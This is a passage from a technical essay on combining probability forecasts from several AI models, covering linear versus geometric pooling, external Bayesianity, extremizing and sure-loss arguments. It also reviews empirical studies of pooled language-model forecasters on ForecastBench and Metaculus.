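Reweighting also requires a record of the models' earlier forecasts, because the operator can't work out the right weights from the current ones alone. Two other models could start with equal weights, both give E a probability of 0.5, and reach the same forecasts after the vote, 0.9 and 0.1. Their pool should then give A a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.74. The theorems below don't apply to reweighting because they cover only rules that use nothing but the current forecasts.

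### External Bayesianity

Madansky called the missing property external Bayesianity. RAND's *Externally Bayesian Groups* page summarizes it as an axiom that the group's decisions should look to an outsider like a Bayesian's. According to *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986), a pooling rule has this property if it gives the same result whether the members pool their opinions before or after learning an experiment's outcome.

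Let L(ω) be the probability of the evidence if ω is the true outcome, and suppose all members agree on L. Member i's updated probability for ω is L(ω)Pᵢ(ω)/cᵢ, where cᵢ is the probability member i gave to the evidence. When the evidence is only that E happened, L is 1 for outcomes in E and 0 for the rest, and cᵢ is Pᵢ(E). A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if pooling the updated forecasts always gives the same result as updating the pooled forecast.

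The logarithmic, or geometric, pool has the property. Before rescaling, its value for ω after the update is

∏ (L(ω)Pᵢ(ω)/cᵢ)^wᵢ = L(ω) × ∏ Pᵢ(ω)^wᵢ / ∏ cᵢ^wᵢ.

The weights sum to 1, so L(ω) appears once, as Bayes' rule requires. The last product is the same for every outcome, so rescaling removes it. In a linear pool, each member's term has its own divisor cᵢ, so rescaling cannot remove them all. Reweighting works because multiplying each weight by cᵢ cancels the divisor.

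In the bill example, the geometric means for "becomes law", "passes committee but not law" and "committee rejects it" are 0.12, 0.12 and 0.4. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.1875, 0.1875 and 0.625, so the pooled probability that the bill becomes law, given that it passes committee, is 0.5. After the committee passes the bill, the models' forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 also pool to 0.5, so there is no gap to exploit.

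Genest (1984) proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain regularity conditions, logarithmic pools are the only externally Bayesian rules. Russell and colleagues reached a similar result by requiring only that the rule handle the learning of events correctly. A rule that also changes continuously with the forecasts and treats all outcomes alike must be a weighted geometric pool, though its weights need not sum to 1 unless the rule also returns any complete forecast that all members share.

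*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) extends the analysis to groups whose members also have different values. In one example, two gentlemen must decide together whether to fight a duel. Their equal-weight linear pool gives a probability of 0.5 that the first man is stronger, 0.1 that the second is, and 0.4 that the second has a better weapon. Then both learn that the second man's weapon is not better.

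| | First man wins | Group's expected value of a duel |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, then update | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Update, then linear pool | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| Geometric pool, in either order | 0.80 | 0.01 |

Not fighting has a value of zero, so with linear pooling the order decides whether they fight. Dietrich proves that if there are at least three possible states of the world, a group can be fully rational over time only if it averages its members' values linearly and pools their beliefs geometrically. The proof assumes that the group's preferences change continuously with its members' preferences, and that when members agree on every probability, the group is indifferent between any two options they are all indifferent between.

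### The conflict with unanimity

The geometric pool avoids the sure loss by giving up the protection that a linear pool offers at a single time. In the bill example, the geometric pool's price for "passes committee but not law" is 0.1875, while the models' probabilities are 0.08 and 0.18, so anyone who buys at that price has an expected loss under both forecasts. The departure is about 0.063.

The geometric pool also protects Acme. It gives each of the four combinations of success and failure a probability of 1/4, so the probability that exactly one succeeds is 1/2. At that probability the stockbroker's first bet looks unprofitable, and the board declines it, although both blocs expect the bet to gain about $560.

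Russell and colleagues show that the conflict also arises with other rules. Suppose two models forecast an election with three candidates, and then both learn that candidate A has lost.

| | A wins | B wins | C wins | B, after A has lost | C, after A has lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1/7 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Model 2 | 4/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Both models give C 2/7 at first, so a rule that respects unanimous probabilities must do the same. If the rule also treats the models alike and the candidates alike, it must divide the rest equally, giving A and B 5/14 each. Updating that pool on A's loss gives B 5/9. But the models' updated forecasts for B and C are mirror images of each other, so pooling them by the same rule must give B and C 1/2 each. No rule that meets these conditions can therefore always give the same result whether it pools before or after updating.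 For two forecasters, Russell and colleagues prove that the conflict remains even if the rule may treat the candidates differently.

A pooling rule that treats two models equally and uses only their current forecasts will therefore either update inconsistently, which allows a sure loss over time, or give some event a different probability from the one both models give it.

Dietrich accepts the second defect because agreement can be spurious, as in the earlier rain-and-heat example. Similarly, Acme's two blocs reach 5/9 for opposite reasons, so the board has grounds to distrust their agreement about the first bet.

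### When the models see different evidence

External Bayesianity assumes that every member learns the same thing. Dietrich's *A theory of Bayesian groups* also considers evidence that reaches only one member. If the evidence only rules out some of the listed outcomes, any geometric pool that gives every member a positive weight handles it correctly, but weaker evidence, such as an opinion poll, causes a problem.

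Suppose two models start at even odds on a bill becoming law, and one of them reads a poll whose result is four times as likely if the bill will pass than if it won't. The odds should become 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. An equal-weight geometric pool takes the square root of 4, giving odds of 2 to 1, or 0.67. If each model has a weight of 1 instead of one half, the pool multiplies the models' odds and gets the correct 4 to 1. But if both models read the same poll, multiplying gives 16 to 1, or 0.94, because the pool counts the poll twice.

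Dietrich proves that no rule based only on current forecasts can handle both cases. The problem disappears if the members' forecasts also cover the poll's result, because learning the result then rules out some of the outcomes they assigned probabilities to. An operator can also make the evidence public by giving every model the same documents.

Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, describe a similar loss of information. Two people with the same prior opinion about a coin's bias each see a different set of 100 tosses. One sees 70 heads and the other sees 30. Geometrically pooling their opinions about the bias has the same effect as seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. The proportion of heads is right, but the pool reflects only half as much evidence as the 200 tosses they saw between them. Linear pooling does worse here because it produces a distribution with two separate peaks.

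### Daily forecasts with fixed weights

An operator who asks several AI models for new forecasts every morning and always averages them with the same weights is in the position of Acme's board. There appears to be no published measurement of how much such systems could lose this way, but the formula for two models gives a rough estimate, and the exposure is small when the models mostly agree. Suppose two equally weighted models differ by 0.2 on the chance of tomorrow's event and by 0.2 on the chance of the forecast outcome if that event happens. The guaranteed gain is 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.01 per ticket, or $10,000 on a contract that pays $1 million.

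The operator can lose money without a clever opponent. A firm might want a license that will be worth $1 million if the bill becomes law and nothing otherwise. Today's pool puts the probability that the bill becomes law at 0.74 if the committee passes it, so the firm agrees to pay $700,000 for the license on that condition. The next day the committee passes the bill, but the pooled probability is now 0.5, so the firm sells the license for $550,000. It has lost $150,000 by reversing its own plan, although the only news was the event it had planned for. A firm that makes a new decision each day and never trades on an earlier one doesn't face this risk.

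To reweight the models, the operator needs each model's probability for the evidence before it arrives. This is practical for scheduled events such as votes, court rulings and economic data releases. For most other news, nobody will have asked the models in advance, and hindsight may distort their estimates if they have already seen the news.

Reweighting also assumes that each model follows Bayes' rule, and language models often don't, as o1-mini's frequent failures on the conditional-probability check suggest. Suppose model 1's probability for A given E is 0.9 today, but its probability for A is only 0.7 after the committee passes the bill, with no other news. The reweighted pool is then 0.58 instead of 0.74, and an opponent could exploit model 1 alone with the same kind of trades.

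For a scheduled event, the operator can calculate the update in advance instead of relying on the models' later answers. They average the models' current probabilities for E and for "A and E", divide the second average by the first, and save the result, which here is 0.74. If E happens and there is no other relevant news, they use 0.74 as the probability of A.

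## When leaving the linear average is justified

The betting argument against non-linear pools in *A Dutch Book argument for linear pooling* assumes that a pooled probability is unacceptable if acting on it means picking one of two options when every member of the pool prefers the other. This assumption is convincing when each member knows everything the operator knows. Usually, though, the operator knows all the forecasts, while each member made theirs without taking the others' into account.

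### Separate evidence

Suppose two models each start at a probability of 0.5 for an event. Each then sees a different piece of evidence that is four times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't, and each reports 0.8. If the two pieces are independent given the outcome, Bayes' rule multiplies the two likelihood ratios, which gives odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.941.

Every linear pool of 0.8 and 0.8 is 0.8. An operator who uses 0.941 therefore departs from the pool by about 0.28, summed over "yes" and "no", and pays 0.14 more for a "yes" ticket than it is worth under either model's forecast. But 0.941 is the right price. Suppose half of 1,000 questions like this one resolve "yes", and each model's evidence points the right way 80% of the time.

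| Reports | Questions | Resolve "yes" | Frequency of "yes" | Linear pool, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.8 | 340 | 320 | 0.941 | 0.8 |
| One 0.8, one 0.2 | 320 | 160 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both 0.2 | 340 | 20 | 0.059 | 0.2 |

Here, pricing tickets by the linear pool loses money. An operator who sells "yes" tickets for 0.8 whenever both models report 0.8 loses an average of 0.14 per ticket.

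Neither model has made a mistake. When model 1 reports 0.8, there is a 68% chance that model 2 will also report 0.8, which makes the event 94.1% likely, and a 32% chance that model 2 will report 0.2, which makes the event 50% likely. The weighted average of these two cases is 0.8. The operator sees both reports and therefore knows which case applies. Either model would move to 0.941 if it were given the other's forecast and reasoned correctly about where it came from, and the unanimous expected loss would disappear.

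Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, use the word "synergy" for a response that takes a probability outside the range of the original opinions. They discuss a person who learns what others think, not a group that needs a single forecast, but the arithmetic is the same. Their rule multiplies the odds, so probabilities of p and q become

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

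In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, a doctor who is 97% sure of a drug dosage asks an equally qualified colleague to work it out independently. The colleague is 96% sure of the same dosage. Averaging would lower the first doctor's confidence to 96.5%, even though the colleague agrees. Multiplying the odds would raise it to about 99.9%.

Justifying some synergy requires only a weak assumption. Suppose you and a friend watch a horse race, and each of you is 80% sure that horse A won. If your friend is more likely to report 80% when A has won than when A has lost, the report is evidence for A, and your confidence should rise whatever it was before. Working out how much it should rise requires stronger assumptions. Multiplying the odds agrees with Bayes' rule if the reports are independent given the outcome and the chance of a report of q is proportional to q when the event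 happens and to 1 − q when it doesn't.

Pools were forced to be linear by the condition that an event's pooled probability may depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. Easwaran and colleagues also use a race to argue against this condition. Suppose two members each give horse A a probability of one third. If they also give B and C one third each, learning each other's opinions should change nothing. But suppose instead that each has strong, separate evidence for B over C, and gives B almost two thirds and C almost nothing. Their combined evidence should make them more confident in B. C's probability is already near zero, so the increase must come from A, which falls to about 0.2. The pooled probability of A therefore has to depend on the members' probabilities for B and C.

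### What the models already share

If both models reached 0.8 from the same piece of evidence, the second report adds no information and the pooled probability should stay at 0.8. Many real cases fall between fully shared and fully independent evidence, and the models' common starting point matters as much as the evidence they collected afterwards.

Easwaran and colleagues describe three friends in Southern California who are planning a day at the beach. All of them know that 80% of days there are sunny. If each gives Saturday an 80% chance of sun, none has learned anything about Saturday in particular, and the group should stay at 80%. In general, the operator multiplies the members' odds and then removes the extra copies of the shared starting odds:

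pooled odds = (product of the members' odds) / (shared starting odds)ⁿ⁻¹.

For two models that both report 0.8 after collecting separate evidence, the result depends heavily on where they started.

| Shared starting probability | Correct pooled probability |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.941 |
| 0.7 | 0.873 |
| 0.8 | 0.800 |
| 0.9 | 0.640 |

In the last row, both models have evidence against the event, so the correct probability is lower than either report. An operator who pushed the average away from one half would move it in the wrong direction.

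When forecasters' opinions are partly dependent, Easwaran and colleagues suggest raising each forecaster's odds to a power. If five forecasters count as only three independent ones, the exponent for each is 3/5. Easwaran and colleagues leave open whether any simple formula handles correlated forecasters in general.

A second opinion can still help when every model has the same documents, because the models may make independent errors in reading them. If two diners separately work out their shares of a restaurant bill and get the same figure, each should become much more confident in it. The gain is smaller when the evidence itself is inconclusive. Suppose two meteorologists study the same data and each is 75% sure that it supports a 60% chance of rain rather than 40%, so each reports 55%. Their agreement makes it 90% likely that they have read the data correctly, which raises the chance of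 rain only to 58%.

Multiplying the odds can go wrong. Suppose two people know that a coin is either fair or lands heads two thirds of the time, and each gives heads a probability of 0.6. Multiplying their odds of heads gives a probability of 0.69, which is higher than either kind of coin allows. If they instead multiply their odds on which coin they have, the probability of heads rises only to about 0.62. So an operator needs to know what the members' evidence is about, as well as whether it is separate.

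### Why averages of calibrated forecasts are underconfident

Both models in the table of 1,000 questions are calibrated, so the events they put at 0.8 happen 80% of the time. Their average is not calibrated, because events happen 94% of the time when it is 0.8 and 6% of the time when it is 0.2. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any weighted average that gives positive weight to at least two different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated. It also lacks sharpness, meaning it stays too far from 0 and 1.

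A short calculation for two forecasters shows why. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, let L = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ be the linear pool, and let E stand for the average over many questions.

1. **Use the members' calibration.** Since events forecast at pᵢ happen with frequency pᵢ, E[pᵢY] = E[pᵢ²]. Therefore E[LY] = w₁E[p₁²] + w₂E[p₂²].
2. **Compare this with the square of the pool.** Expanding L² gives E[L²] = w₁E[p₁²] + w₂E[p₂²] − w₁w₂E[(p₁ − p₂)²].
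3. **Subtract.** The result is E[L(Y − L)] = w₁w₂E[(p₁ − p₂)²].

If L were calibrated, the left side would be zero, but the right side is positive whenever both weights are positive and the forecasts sometimes differ. So when L changes, the frequency of the outcome changes by more, on average. In the example, when L is 0.30 above the overall frequency of 0.5, the actual frequency is 0.44 above 0.5.

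This calculation measures underconfidence relative to the base rate of such events, which may not be 50%. If only 10% of the events in a category happen, an average forecast of 0.2 for one of them is probably too low.

Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is to average the forecasts and then pass the result through an adjustable curve based on the beta distribution. The operator fits the curve to past outcomes, so it can correct for members that were not calibrated. A fixed push towards 0 and 1 can't do this. If two models each report 0.95 when their shared evidence warrants only 0.8, extremizing moves the pooled forecast above 0.95, even further from 0.8.

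### Extremizing as a correction for missing information

Before there was much theory to explain why extremizing averages worked, people did it because it worked well. Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave two intuitive reasons in 2014. One is that a sensible forecaster who knows some evidence is missing stays closer to one half, but the group as a whole is missing less evidence. The other is that random errors near either end of the scale can go further towards the middle than towards that end, so they pull the average towards the middle.

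Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, turned the point about missing information into a formal model. They begin with a basket holding one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see a flip land heads, so each reports a 2/3 probability that the coin is two-headed. If they saw the same flip, the pooled probability should be 2/3. If they saw different flips, it should be 4/5. As in Dietrich's poll example, no formula that uses only the reports can be right in both cases.

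In their full model, many small pieces of information count for or against the event, and the event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees the sum of some of the pieces and reports the correct probability given that sum. With N forecasters who each see a share δ of the information, of which any two have a proportion λ in common, the best use of their reports has a simple form. The operator converts each probability to a probit score (the point on a standard bell curve with that much of the area to its left), averages the scores, multiplies the average by

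γ√(1 − δ) / √(1 − γδ), where γ = N / ((N − 1)λ + 1),

and converts the result back to a probability. If the forecasters all see the same information, λ and γ are both 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the average stands. Suppose two forecasters each see 30% of the information and report 0.8. The pooled probability should be 0.80 if their information is identical, 0.887 if half of it overlaps, and 0.987 if none does. The last figure exceeds the earlier 0.941 because the pieces jointly decide the outcome in this model, which makes agreement between separate pieces more telling.

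Satopää and colleagues prove that when forecasters have different amounts of information, extremizing the average probit score slightly, by pushing it away from one half, is more likely to improve it than to worsen it. Extremizing can still worsen a forecast, and the model assumes that the event has a prior probability of 50%. They recommend extremizing more when there are many forecasters, or when the forecasters are expert and diverse, and less when the forecasters work together, share sources or face a hard problem. Copies of one language model with the same search results share sources, so their forecasts need little extremizing.

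Even when leaving the linear average is justified, extremizing each answer separately can create a sure loss if the questions are linked, as shown earlier. The operator therefore has to adjust the whole distribution over outcomes.

### Expertise that differs by topic

Hill (2023), in *Confidence, consensus and aggregation*, describes two members of a central bank committee who will approve an interest-rate rise only if it is likely to do limited harm to both the labor market and the real estate sector. Laura, a labor specialist, gives limited harm a probability of 0.9 in the labor market and 0.1 in real estate. Ray, a real estate specialist, gives 0.1 and 0.9. Both put the chance of limited harm in both sectors at 0.09, so every linear pool of their forecasts is also 0.09, and the committee rejects the rise. If each specialist is right about their own field and the sectors are independent,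 the chance is 0.81.

These are the same numbers as in the earlier blizzard and interest-rate example, where an operator who used each model for its own subject had an expected loss of 0.8 under both forecasts. Whether the operator should worry depends on the evidence for the specialization. Under Laura's forecast, all of the expected loss comes from the real estate ticket, and under Ray's, it all comes from the labor ticket. In each case, the committee has reason to trust the other specialist. If the specialists are right in their own fields, the two tickets are worth the 1.8 they cost.

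Hill proposes asking the members how confident they are in each judgment. Each member puts forward only the judgments they hold with at least a certain confidence, and the group looks for probability distributions that fit all of them. If Laura insists only on 0.9 for labor and Ray only on 0.9 for real estate, any distribution that satisfies both gives limited harm in both sectors a probability of at least 0.8. The apparent consensus on 0.09 disappears because it depended on judgments that neither member put forward. Linear pooling is a special case of this method, under particular assumptions about how confidence decreases with distance from each opinion.

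In a simplified model, Hill shows that this method is more accurate on average than linear pooling. The model relies on psychologists' finding that in many domains people's confidence correlates with their accuracy. Language models' stated confidence can be a poor guide, as it was on the two-step questions about film directors, so an operator would do better to rely on each model's record by topic. Choosing weights question by question gives up the linear pool's protection against exploitation, so that record must also be long enough to separate expertise from luck.

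### Shared judgments of independence

Averaging can make two events correlated in the pooled forecast even when every member thinks they are independent, as in the earlier rain-and-heat example. Easwaran and colleagues give a version with two coins, where one person thinks each coin lands heads with probability 1/3, another thinks 2/3, and both treat the flips as independent. The average gives 5/18 to two heads, 5/18 to two tails, and 4/18 to each mixed result. If the first coin lands heads, the average's probability for heads on the second rises from 1/2 to 5/9. Multiplying the two people's probabilities for each result and rescaling gives 1/4 to every result, so the flips stay independent.

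More generally, Easwaran and colleagues prove that their rule preserves independence between two whole questions, such as which city is the capital of Uruguay and which country will win the World Cup. The philosopher Carl Wagner's answer for linear pooling, which resembles the premise-based approach, is to average the two coins' chances of heads and then assume independence. Easwaran and colleagues agree that this is sometimes the obvious thing to do, but object that linear pooling itself includes no rule for when to do it.

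As with rain and heat, preserving independence leads to expected losses. Both people give the coins a 4/9 chance of landing on different sides, while the independent pool gives 1/2, a departure of 0.11.

Whether to leave the linear average depends on how the members' errors are related. If one of the two people is right about both coins, the average is correct. The first flip is then evidence about whom to believe, and should change the forecast for the second. If being wrong about one coin is unrelated to being wrong about the other, the correlation between the flips is an artifact of the averaging. For AI forecasters, the first case is more plausible for two questions about the same economy than for a question about football and one about geography.

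### Does the accuracy argument still apply?

Pettigrew's accuracy argument does not rule out every one of these departures. It shows that for any non-linear pool, some linear pool has higher expected accuracy by every member's probabilities. In the first example, 0.8 does have higher expected accuracy than 0.941 by both models' probabilities. But on the 340 questions where both report 0.8, the average squared error, summed over "yes" and "no", is 0.151 for a pooled forecast of 0.8 and 0.111 for 0.941. The expectations are wrong on these questions because each is based on one model's forecast, made without the other's report.

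Pettigrew defends linear pooling only as a summary of a group's opinions, not of what its members know between them. In an example, two historians, Jonathan and Josie, search separate archives for two documents that together would prove a controversial theory. Each finds one document and thinks the other is unlikely to turn up, so both give the theory a low probability. A summary of their opinions should also give it a low probability, but a summary of what they know between them should give it a high one, because the two documents together prove it.

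He also describes a way to get from one to the other, in which the members learn each other's probabilities, update on them, and then pool their new opinions. In the first example, both models update to 0.941, so every linear pool of their updated forecasts is also 0.941. An operator who wants an accurate forecast rather than a record of opinion can therefore keep averaging, but has to average what the members would think after a full exchange of information.

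Several writers go further and recommend combining the evidence directly. Kinney (2022), in *Why Average When You Can Stack?*, replies to Pettigrew that if accuracy is all that matters, a group should combine its members' statistical models where it can, instead of their probabilities. *Mixing Expert Opinion* points out that a listener can sometimes work out the evidence behind an expert's opinion, and should then update on that evidence. In the first example, a report of 0.8 from a model known to have started at 0.5 implies evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) shows that, for opinions about objective chances, multiplying odds adds the other person's evidence to one's own.

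### Matching the pool to the scoring rule

Neyman and Roughgarden give a reason to choose between pools that doesn't depend on the members' evidence. They start from how forecasters are paid. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which forecasters maximize their expected payment by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. The quadratic rule pays 2p(j) − Σp(k)² when outcome j happens, and the logarithmic rule pays ln p(j).

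Suppose a client pays an operator by one of these rules, and the operator pays each expert by the same rule, scaled by the expert's weight. The linear pool maximizes the operator's worst-case profit under the quadratic rule, and the logarithmic pool does so under the logarithmic rule. In both cases, the profit is the same whatever the outcome. For example, if two equally weighted experts report 0.9 and 0.5, the linear pool is 0.7. Under the quadratic rule, if the event happens, the operator earns 0.82 from the client and pays the experts a total of 0.74, for a profit of 0.08. If it doesn't happen, the operator earns 0.02 from the client and a net 0.06 from the experts, which is also a profit of 0.08.

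The general recipe starts with a truthful forecaster's expected payment as a function of the forecast. The operator takes the slopes of this function at each expert's forecast, averages them using the experts' weights, and finds the forecast whose slopes equal those averages. Under the quadratic rule, the slopes are proportional to the probabilities. Under the logarithmic rule, they are proportional to the logarithms of the probabilities, up to an added constant. Forecasts of 0.01 and 0.001 can therefore get very different scores under the logarithmic rule, but they get almost the same score under the quadratic rule. An operator who cares about that difference has a reason to use the logarithmic pool.

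The members may still object, because even under the logarithmic rule they can expect the linear pool to do better. In the election example, both models gave C a probability of 0.1, and the logarithmic pool gives C 0.150. Under the logarithmic rule, the logarithmic pool's profit over the experts' average payment is 0.407 whoever wins. The equal-weight linear pool makes 0.464 if A or B wins and nothing if C wins, so both models expect it to make 0.418. The logarithmic pool insures the operator against a win by C, but its expected profit is slightly lower.

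This argument gives no support to synergy, since both pools return 0.8 when both members report 0.8.

### A stricter constraint on bets

Elkin proposed No Regrets, the rule against any trade that even one member expects to lose on, in the journal *Ergo*. In Elkin's example, a couple is looking at a used car that one partner thinks is worth $10,000 and the other thinks is worth $6,000. They compromise by offering $8,000, and the second partner immediately regrets the offer.

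Since no linear pool can meet this standard when the members disagree, Elkin proposes "opinion agglomeration", in which the group keeps every linear pool of its members' forecasts as its opinion. The lowest probability in this set is the group's buying limit, and the highest is its selling limit. Elkin supports the standard with experiments by Weaver and Frederick, which suggest that people often refuse to trade because they dislike bad deals, not only because they dislike giving things up. A variant of opinion agglomeration that keeps only the members' own forecasts also preserves unanimous judgments of independence.

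Agglomeration protects the members from regret by giving up trades. Elkin replies that regret over a missed bet is a different kind of regret, because it arises only after the outcome is known. This is a fair answer for a group that can stay out of the market. But a governor who must decide whether to evacuate a city can't abstain, and a range from 10% to 70% doesn't settle the decision.

The standard also doesn't account for separate evidence. When both models report 0.8, the agglomerated range shrinks to the single price of 0.8, so the group will sell a ticket worth 0.941 at that price. No member regrets the sale, because regret under No Regrets depends on the forecasts members made before hearing from each other.

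### How much to depart

When an operator pools two reports of 0.8, using 0.941 misprices the ticket by 0.14 if the members' evidence was shared, and using the average of 0.8 misprices it by the same amount if their evidence was separate. The operator therefore needs to know whether information about how the members' evidence overlaps supports leaving the average.

Partial information about whether two models share evidence supports a partial departure from the average. Suppose both models start from 50%, and the operator thinks it equally likely that they used the same evidence or independent evidence. Both would report 0.8 on half of all questions if they used the same evidence, but on only 34% if their evidence was independent. Seeing both report 0.8 therefore lowers the probability of independent evidence from 50% to about 40%. The best pooled probability is then 0.857, a departure of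 about 0.11.

Past results and records of which documents each model retrieved can help the operator estimate how much the models' evidence overlaps. Of fifty comparable questions on which both models reported 0.8, about 80% should have resolved "yes" if their evidence was shared and about 94% if it was independent. Chance would typically shift that share by only about 3 to 6 percentage points, so even fifty questions are informative. Without records or past results, the operator can't tell whether 0.8 or 0.941 is the better pooled probability, because the models' reports are the same in both cases.

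## How accurate pooled AI forecasters and judges have been

In the first well-known test of pooled AI forecasts, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, 2024) put 31 yes-or-no questions from a live forecasting tournament to 12 language models and took the median answer to each. The medians were about as accurate as the combined forecasts of 925 people. Studies from 2025 and 2026 use more questions, and many fit the pooling rule to past results. Several of the rules that did best in these studies are not linear pools.

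### Plain averages

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several AI agents search the news and forecast independently. On 498 ForecastBench questions, a single run had a Brier score of 0.1182, and the equal-weight average of ten runs had 0.1140. The median did about as well, at 0.1138. The average is a linear pool. The median also stays within the range of the runs on each question, but no fixed weights reproduce it, because the runs that determine it change from one question to the next.

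The pool's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the average squared distance between the members and the pool, by the identity given earlier. If two models give 0.9 and 0.5 and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The pool of 0.7 is 0.2 from each forecast, so its squared error is 0.13 − 0.04 = 0.09. The pool's squared error is therefore never higher than the members' average, but it can be higher than the best member's, as it is here.

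Alur and colleagues also mixed their system's forecasts with prediction-market prices, using non-negative weights that summed to 1. On 1,610 questions about 322 actively traded markets, the prices had a Brier score of 0.111 and the system had 0.126. A mixture with about two thirds of the weight on the price scored 0.106, better than either. On 76 ForecastBench questions, the system scored 0.075, well ahead of the prices at 0.097, and the mixture scored 0.079, slightly worse than the system alone.

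### Correlated errors

Averaging helps less when the models make the same mistakes. Suppose the errors of n models all have the same variance, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average's error is then [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n] times that of a single model. With a correlation of 0.8, a second model reduces the variance by 10%, ten models reduce it by 18%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 20%.

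Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of GPT-OSS-120B trained to forecast. They used 113 questions from a 2025 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Of the 101 combinations with at most three forecasts from any model, the best had two forecasts from the trained GPT-OSS-120B and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok.

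Aitchison and colleagues then removed each model in turn and found the best division among the rest. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, removing Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, although it ranked only third on its own. Removing the trained model lowered the score by about 0.6. Removing Gemini or GPT-5 lowered it by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other. These differences are small for a sample of 113 questions. Aitchison and colleagues also chose the best division on the same questions they used for scoring, and they gave no confidence intervals. They regard the ranking of the models as more reliable than the sizes of the gaps.

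Their rule is a linear pool that also raises any pooled probability below 0.05 to 0.05 and lowers any above 0.95 to 0.95. This adds at most 0.10 to the departure on a single question, but it can do more harm across many linked questions. If an operator applied the rule separately to each of 30 candidates in an election, the prices would total at least 1.5, and an opponent could sell the operator all 30 tickets for a guaranteed gain of at least 0.5.

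### Pairs of weaker models

In the largest of these studies, *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), Peng, Luo and colleagues tested whether two weaker models can together match a stronger one. They used forecasts that 70 language models made for ForecastBench between July 2024 and June 2026. They sorted the models into 16 overlapping groups, so that all the models in a group had answered the same 1,000 or more questions. In each group, they took the most accurate model as the target and paired the remaining models in every possible way, which gave 1,121 pairs in total.

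For each pair, they fitted one non-negative coefficient per model on half the questions and tested them on the other half. The learned linear rule multiplies each model's probability by its coefficient, adds the two products and caps the total at 1. The learned log-odds rule does the same with log-odds, without the cap, and converts the total back to a probability.

| Rule | Groups in which some pair matched or beat the target | Pairs that matched or beat the target | Pairs that did at least as well as both of their members |
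|---|---|---|---|
| Learned linear | 11 of 16 | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Learned log-odds | 8 of 16 | 7.5% | 91.2% |
| Simple average | 8 of 16 | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Log-odds average | 8 of 16 | 4.6% | 61.5% |

Peng and colleagues picked each group's best pair by its results on the test questions, which makes pooling look better in the group results than it would if the pair were chosen in advance, as a user has to do. Most pairs fell short of the target. However, the researchers also picked the target by its test results, which makes it harder to beat.

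They repeated the analysis with nine groups whose models had at least 4,000 questions in common. The learned linear rule yielded a successful pair in eight of these groups, and the log-odds rule in five. The table gives Brier scores for six of the nine groups.

| Target | Target's score | Best pair under the linear rule | Coefficients | Linear pair's score | Best log-odds pair's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
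| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.153 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, QwQ-32B | 0.383, 0.412 | 0.137 | 0.143 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.154 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 | 0.420, 0.251 | 0.147 | 0.167 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.177 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large | 0.522, 0.141 | 0.148 | 0.170 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.168 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B | 0.595, 0.075 | 0.141 | 0.164 |
| Magistral Medium | 0.159 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 | 0.373, 0.362 | 0.138 | 0.153 |
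| o4-mini | 0.144 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 | 0.443, 0.248 | 0.146 | 0.167 |

Adding more models made little difference to the linear rule's results. In the original 16 groups, it produced a successful combination in 11 groups with two models, 12 with three, and 11 with four or five. The log-odds rule improved from 8 groups with two models to 11 with three, but no further.

### Coefficients that do not sum to 1

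The learned linear rule's coefficients need not sum to 1, so it can give a probability that no linear pool would give. In the table above, they total between 0.66 and 0.79. If both models give an event a probability of 0.8, the rule with coefficients of 0.595 and 0.075 gives it 0.536, while every linear pool gives it 0.8. The departure, summed over "yes" and "no", is about 0.53. An operator who sells a "yes" ticket at the pooled price has an expected loss of 0.264 under both forecasts.

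The rule can also create a sure loss from coherent forecasts. If the operator also asks about the opposite event, both models give it 0.2, and the rule gives it 0.134. The two prices total 0.67, so an opponent who buys both tickets gains 0.33 whatever happens. An opponent can make the same gain on any list of mutually exclusive answers that covers all cases. Such lists can come up in this kind of test, since ForecastBench includes questions about combinations of events, such as rain in both of two cities or in only one. An operator can avoid the sure loss on a single question by pooling only the "yes" forecasts and subtracting the result from 1 for the "no" probability, but the expected loss remains.

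In effect, the rule is a linear pool with a third member that has a weight of 0.33 and assigns every event a probability of zero. This member improves accuracy if the real models tend to overestimate the chance of a "yes".

The fitted coefficients suggest that much of the improvement comes from this correction. In nine of the 16 original groups, the best linear pair's coefficients totaled 0.81 or less, and that pair beat the target in eight of them. In the other seven groups, the coefficients totaled between 0.99 and 1.06, and the best pair beat the target in only three. (The groups also contain models of different ages, which may explain part of the pattern.)

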